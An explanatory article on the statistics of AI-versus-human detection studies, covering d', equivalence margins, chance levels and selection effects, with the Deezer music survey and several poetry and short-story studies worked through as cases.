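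With few items per judge, the first correction pulls d' towards zero. If every judge had a true d' of 1 and a neutral criterion but saw only two AI and two human items, their corrected values would average about 0.74. With one item of each kind, the average would be 0.52. This bias makes equivalence easier to claim, and recruiting more judges doesn't remove it. Leaving out judges with extreme rates is worse, because it discards the most skilled and the most biased judges.

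A mixed model doesn't need the correction because it uses each answer directly. Researchers who calculate a d' for each judge should give each judge enough items, apply the same correction to all judges and report which correction they used.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that accuracy lies inside the margin. Suppose judges get 440 of 860 independent pairs right, or 51.2%. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely beforehand, the probability that true accuracy is between 45% and 55% is about 99%. Many people find this probability easier to interpret than a p-value, but the analysis still requires a margin. *Equivalence tests*, a statistics tutorial, calls the range inside the margin the region of practical equivalence.

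A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the same example, the hypothesis that accuracy is exactly 50% predicts the result about 19 times better than the hypothesis that any accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the alternative is that accuracy lies between 45% and 55%, the factor is only about 2. The first comparison is mainly evidence against large effects, which few people expected. A researcher who reports that the Bayes factor supports chance should therefore state the alternative hypothesis and give the factor for other reasonable alternatives.

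Bayesian mixed models are useful when there are few judges or items, because their final interval includes the uncertainty about how much judges and items vary. But with only 46 judgments of human texts, the result would still depend heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions.

### A minimal reporting table

The figures below describe an imaginary paired study. For a single-item study, the numbers of hits, false alarms, AI items and human items should replace the number of correct answers.

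| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin, fixed before data collection | 45% to 55% correct, or a d' between −0.18 and 0.18 |
| Reason for the margin | A single reader would gain little from a smaller advantage |
| Sample | 150 judges, 300 pairs, 3,000 judgments |
| Judgments per judge and per pair | 20 and 10 |
| Correct answers | 1,530 (51.0%) |
| 90% interval, allowing for judges and pairs | 48.9% to 53.1%, or a d' from −0.04 to 0.11 |
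| Variation in true accuracy between judges | Standard deviation of 8 points |
| Variation in true accuracy between pairs | Standard deviation of 12 points |
| Method | Mixed model with terms for judges and pairs |
| Exclusions and corrections for extreme rates | None |
| Conclusion | Average accuracy is within 5 points of chance, but some pairs are easier than others and some are misleading |

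## Checking a published claim step by step

Headlines about AI and human work usually give one percentage and omit most of the information in that table. A reader who has the paper or press release can often find enough of the missing information in ten minutes to understand what the percentage means.

1. Find the exact question the judges answered. "Who wrote this?", "Which is better?" and "Did anything seem odd?" measure different things.
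2. Name the protocol by counting the items a judge saw before answering, and check whether the judges knew they were looking for AI.
3. Work out how often someone who guesses would succeed under the study's scoring rule.
4. Look for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, if necessary in the supplementary data.
5. Find the share of AI items and what the researchers told judges about it.
6. Calculate d' from the two rates. If one is missing, try several plausible values to see what range of d' the published figure allows.
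7. Find out how many AI and human items there were, and how the researchers chose them.
8. Rewrite the headline as a sentence that names the judges, the material and the task, and gives the result beside its chance level.

The third step is easy for a single question with two options, where guessing succeeds half the time, but it often goes wrong when a study scores several answers together.

### Chance levels for several answers at once

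If success means answering all k two-option questions correctly, a guesser succeeds (1/2)^k of the time. If success means getting most of them right, we count the sets of answers that qualify. A quiz with eight stories has 256 possible sets of answers, and 37 of them contain at least six right answers, so a guesser has a 14.5% chance of scoring six or more. That chance rises to 24% if readers know that exactly four of the stories are AI and always label four as AI, because 17 of the 70 ways to choose four stories give at least six right answers.

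A strict rule also makes capable judges look unskilled. With a d' of 1 and a neutral cut-off, a judge classifies about 69% of single items correctly but gets three in a row right only 33% of the time. Even with a d' of 2, the judge would fail a three-item test 40% of the time.

### "97% can't tell": the Deezer survey

In November 2025, the music streaming company Deezer announced that it and the polling firm Ipsos had found that "97% of people can't tell the difference" between AI and human music. The Star ran a Reuters story, *Are you listening to bots?* (2025), with a headline that called AI music "virtually undetectable".

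Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants had to determine whether the tracks were fully AI-generated, and 97% "failed" (Deezer, 2025). Two of the clips were AI and one was human (Oman Observer, *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing*, 2025). All three were rock music, and the human clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy (TechCentral.ie, *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music*, 2025). This was therefore closest to a single-item test in which two-thirds of the clips were AI-generated, although listeners could compare them.

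Deezer's description doesn't define failure, and the chance level depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts as success | Guessers who fail |
|---|---|
| At least one clip right | 12.5% |
| At least two clips right | 50% |
| Finding the human clip, knowing there is only one | 66.7% |
| All three clips right | 87.5% |

The last rule is the most likely. If two right answers had been enough to pass, a 97% failure rate would mean that listeners recognised at most 3% of the AI clips, unless they also called the human clip AI more than half the time. Deezer would probably have reported such an extraordinary result directly.

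If all three answers had to be right, random guessing would have produced a failure rate of 87.5%, so guessing would account for most of the 97%. But the difference between the two rates is too large to be sampling error. Among 9,000 people, random guessing would have produced about 1,125 successes, and the survey found about 270.

A bias towards one answer could explain the gap, because anyone who gives the same answer for all three clips fails. If all listeners behave alike and judge each clip independently, the share who succeed is H² × (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, so very different pairs of rates can give the same 3%.

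| AI clips called AI | Human clip called AI | All three right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52% | 3% | −0.72 |
| 19% | 19% | 3% | 0 |
| 97% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 18% | 5% | 3% | 0.73 |

The 97% could therefore mean that listeners can't hear any difference, that they hear one but misread it, or that they hear one but rarely say "AI". The word "fully" may have made listeners less likely to say "AI", since someone who suspected an AI voice over real guitars could reasonably answer no. Deezer could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the percentage of people who called each of the three clips AI.

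Even those numbers would describe only two AI clips and one 55-year-old human recording. The survey does support this sentence: "About 3% of listeners correctly sorted three rock clips into AI and human, a test that 12.5% would pass by tossing coins." That sentence still assumes that success meant three right answers.

### Poems that readers got wrong

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked non-experts in poetry whether individual poems were written by AI or a human poet. ChatGPT wrote the AI poems in imitation of famous poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Ginsberg. Across 16,340 judgments, readers were right 46.6% of the time, and they judged AI poems to be human-written more often than poems that were.

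The 50% chance level is easy to confirm here, because a chi-squared test against it gives N × (2 × accuracy − 1)², or about 76, which matches the published 75.13 apart from rounding. The abstract doesn't give separate hit and false-alarm rates, but with equal numbers of AI and human poems, 46.6% accuracy means the hit rate was 6.8 points below the false-alarm rate. If readers favored neither answer, d' was about −0.17. If they were reluctant to say "AI" and flagged 20% of the AI poems, d' was about −0.22. The missing rates therefore affect the result much less than in the music survey.

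A negative d' contradicts the word "indistinguishable" in the title, because readers responded to a difference but misinterpreted it. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) repeats the contradiction. It reports that readers "can't distinguish" the poems, then quotes Machery describing the AI poems as "more human than human". Defending the title on the grounds that the effect is tiny would be a claim of equivalence, which needs a margin. A d' of −0.17 predicts 45% accuracy on pairs, which is right at the edge of a 5-point margin around chance (50%).

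Porter and Machery suggest that AI poems are simpler and easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI. If so, the result depends on the choice of poets. It might have been different with greeting-card verse written by people, or with readers who know Dickinson well.

The small p-value also depends on treating all the judgments as independent. If they were spread evenly over 100 poems, each poem was judged about 163 times, and a correlation of 0.11 between judgments of the same poem would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. That much correlation is plausible, since accuracy would only have to vary between poems with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudged these particular poems than that they would misjudge a new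 set.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, criticizes the quality of the AI poems. Both this criticism and the detection result could be right, since non-experts can mistake a banal poem for a human one and enjoy it more. An accurate headline would be "Non-experts took ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets for human work slightly more often than the poets' own poems."

### Picking the best outputs

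Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested how much the selection of poems matters. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the opening lines of human poems and had it write several continuations. They paired each human poem with either a randomly chosen AI poem or the one people had picked as the best. Participants, who earned money for right answers, could detect the randomly chosen poems but could not reliably detect the picked ones.

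The paper's subtitle says that people "cannot differentiate" AI poetry from human poetry, but this is true only of the poems that a human editor picked. GPT-2 wrote both sets of poems, so people's failure to detect the picked ones reflects the editor's choices as well as the model's writing.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a judge has a d' of 1 when telling a model's unselected poems from human ones. An editor who sees the poems exactly as the judge does then keeps the most human-looking one from each batch.

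| Poems in each batch | Judge's accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 32% |

With batches of five, the judge falls below chance even though the model hasn't improved. Real editors will have a smaller effect because they disagree with judges and often look for the best poem rather than the most human-looking one. Researchers can produce the same effect unintentionally by discarding outputs with obvious faults or by trying several prompts and keeping the best one.

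Testing only selected outputs is sometimes appropriate. Someone who submits AI poems to a magazine will probably choose the best of many, so a test of what editors would notice should use selected poems, but a test of a chatbot that answers customers unsupervised should use a random sample of its replies. In either case, the paper should state how many outputs the model produced for each one the judges saw.

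The same check applies to the human texts. Famous poems have been selected by editors and readers over a long time, whereas a paid online worker may write one poem in ten minutes. If AI stories are as good as those of professional writers, readers will prefer each half the time. If the researchers instead use human writers whose stories are one standard deviation worse, readers will prefer the AI stories 76% of the time. Weak human writing can also make AI text harder to detect. If formulaic human writing looks half a standard deviation more AI-like than other human writing, a d' of 1 falls to 0.5, and accuracy on pairs falls from 76% to 64%.

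How the AI text is produced can reverse a result. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which writing experts judged people's stories to be better than those of an AI given only simple instructions, though many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. When the researchers trained the AI on authors' books, even experts often preferred its writing. A headline about this study could therefore report that experts prefer human writing or that they prefer AI writing, depending on which condition it described.

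### Short stories: preference and detection

In August 2026, news outlets reported on a short-story study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. The Star's headline, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), was about detection, while ABC Color's, *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas con IA* (2026), was about readers' preference for AI stories. The study measured detection and preference in different participants.

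MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes a first experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told participants who had written the story, sometimes falsely, and asked them to rate it, so the responses provide no evidence about whether people can detect AI writing.

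Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories rated 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. It states that each participant read six stories, but the preprint, *Bot or not*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East both report that each read one. A 6% higher rating doesn't mean that 6% more readers preferred the AI stories. For example, if human stories averaged 5 points, a 6% advantage would be 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, readers would then prefer the AI story in about 57% of random pairs.

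In two detection experiments, another 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and had to say which one a human wrote. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

The preprint describes the task slightly differently, as guessing each story's origins. If readers could label the two stories independently and had to get both right, guessing would succeed only 25% of the time, and both results would be well above chance. But the preprint also states that participants did no better than chance, which fits only a chance level of 50%. As results on pairs, 39% and 52% correspond to d' values of about −0.39 and 0.07.

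Both results are "no better than chance", but they differ. If about half of the 905 people took each test, 39% is almost five standard errors below 50%, and it would be compatible with guessing only if fewer than about 80 people had taken that test. The 52% result is compatible with guessing, but its 90% interval would run from about 48% to 56%, so it doesn't establish equivalence to chance within 5 points.

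The Star reports that "four in 10" participants identified the AI stories but omits the 52%. It also describes nearly 2,000 participants as unable to tell the difference, a count that seems to include people the researchers never asked to detect anything. A reader who doesn't know that guessing would give five in ten may think that 40% of people can identify AI stories.

The small number of stories is also a problem. If the detection tests used only three pairs, just as the first experiment used three themes, accuracy of 50% on two pairs and 17% on the third would average 39%. One human story that struck readers as artificial could then explain the whole result. The quality ratings have the same weakness because they cover only three stories of each kind.

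A fair summary would be: "Readers correctly picked the human story from a pair 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. Other readers, who were told truthfully or falsely who the author was, rated three ChatGPT stories somewhat higher than three human ones."

### When the paper leaves out the numbers

A hit rate without a false-alarm rate puts no limit on d', but readers can sometimes work out the missing rate from overall accuracy and the share of AI items, p:

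false-alarm rate = 1 − (accuracy − p × hit rate)/(1 − p)

If judges caught 70% of the AI texts and were right on 60% of all texts, half of which were AI, they must have flagged 50% of the human texts as AI. That gives a d' of 0.52. Without the overall accuracy, we can conclude only that judges caught 70% of the AI texts, not whether they could tell the two kinds apart.

Overall accuracy alone is more useful if the share of AI items is known. Suppose people average 65% on an online quiz. If half the texts are AI, d' is at least about 0.77, because bias towards either answer can only lower the score. But if two-thirds of the texts come from one source, AI or human, someone who always gives that answer will score 67% without any ability to tell them apart.

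Without counts, it is harder to judge how certain a result is. A test statistic can sometimes replace them. In the poetry study, for example, readers can recover the accuracy from the chi-squared value and the number of judgments. When a paper gives only a percentage, readers can calculate how large the sample would have to be for the conclusion to hold, then consider whether the study could have been that large. If that remains unclear, the claim is unproven, though not necessarily false. "People can't tell" should then be changed to "this study doesn't show whether people can tell".
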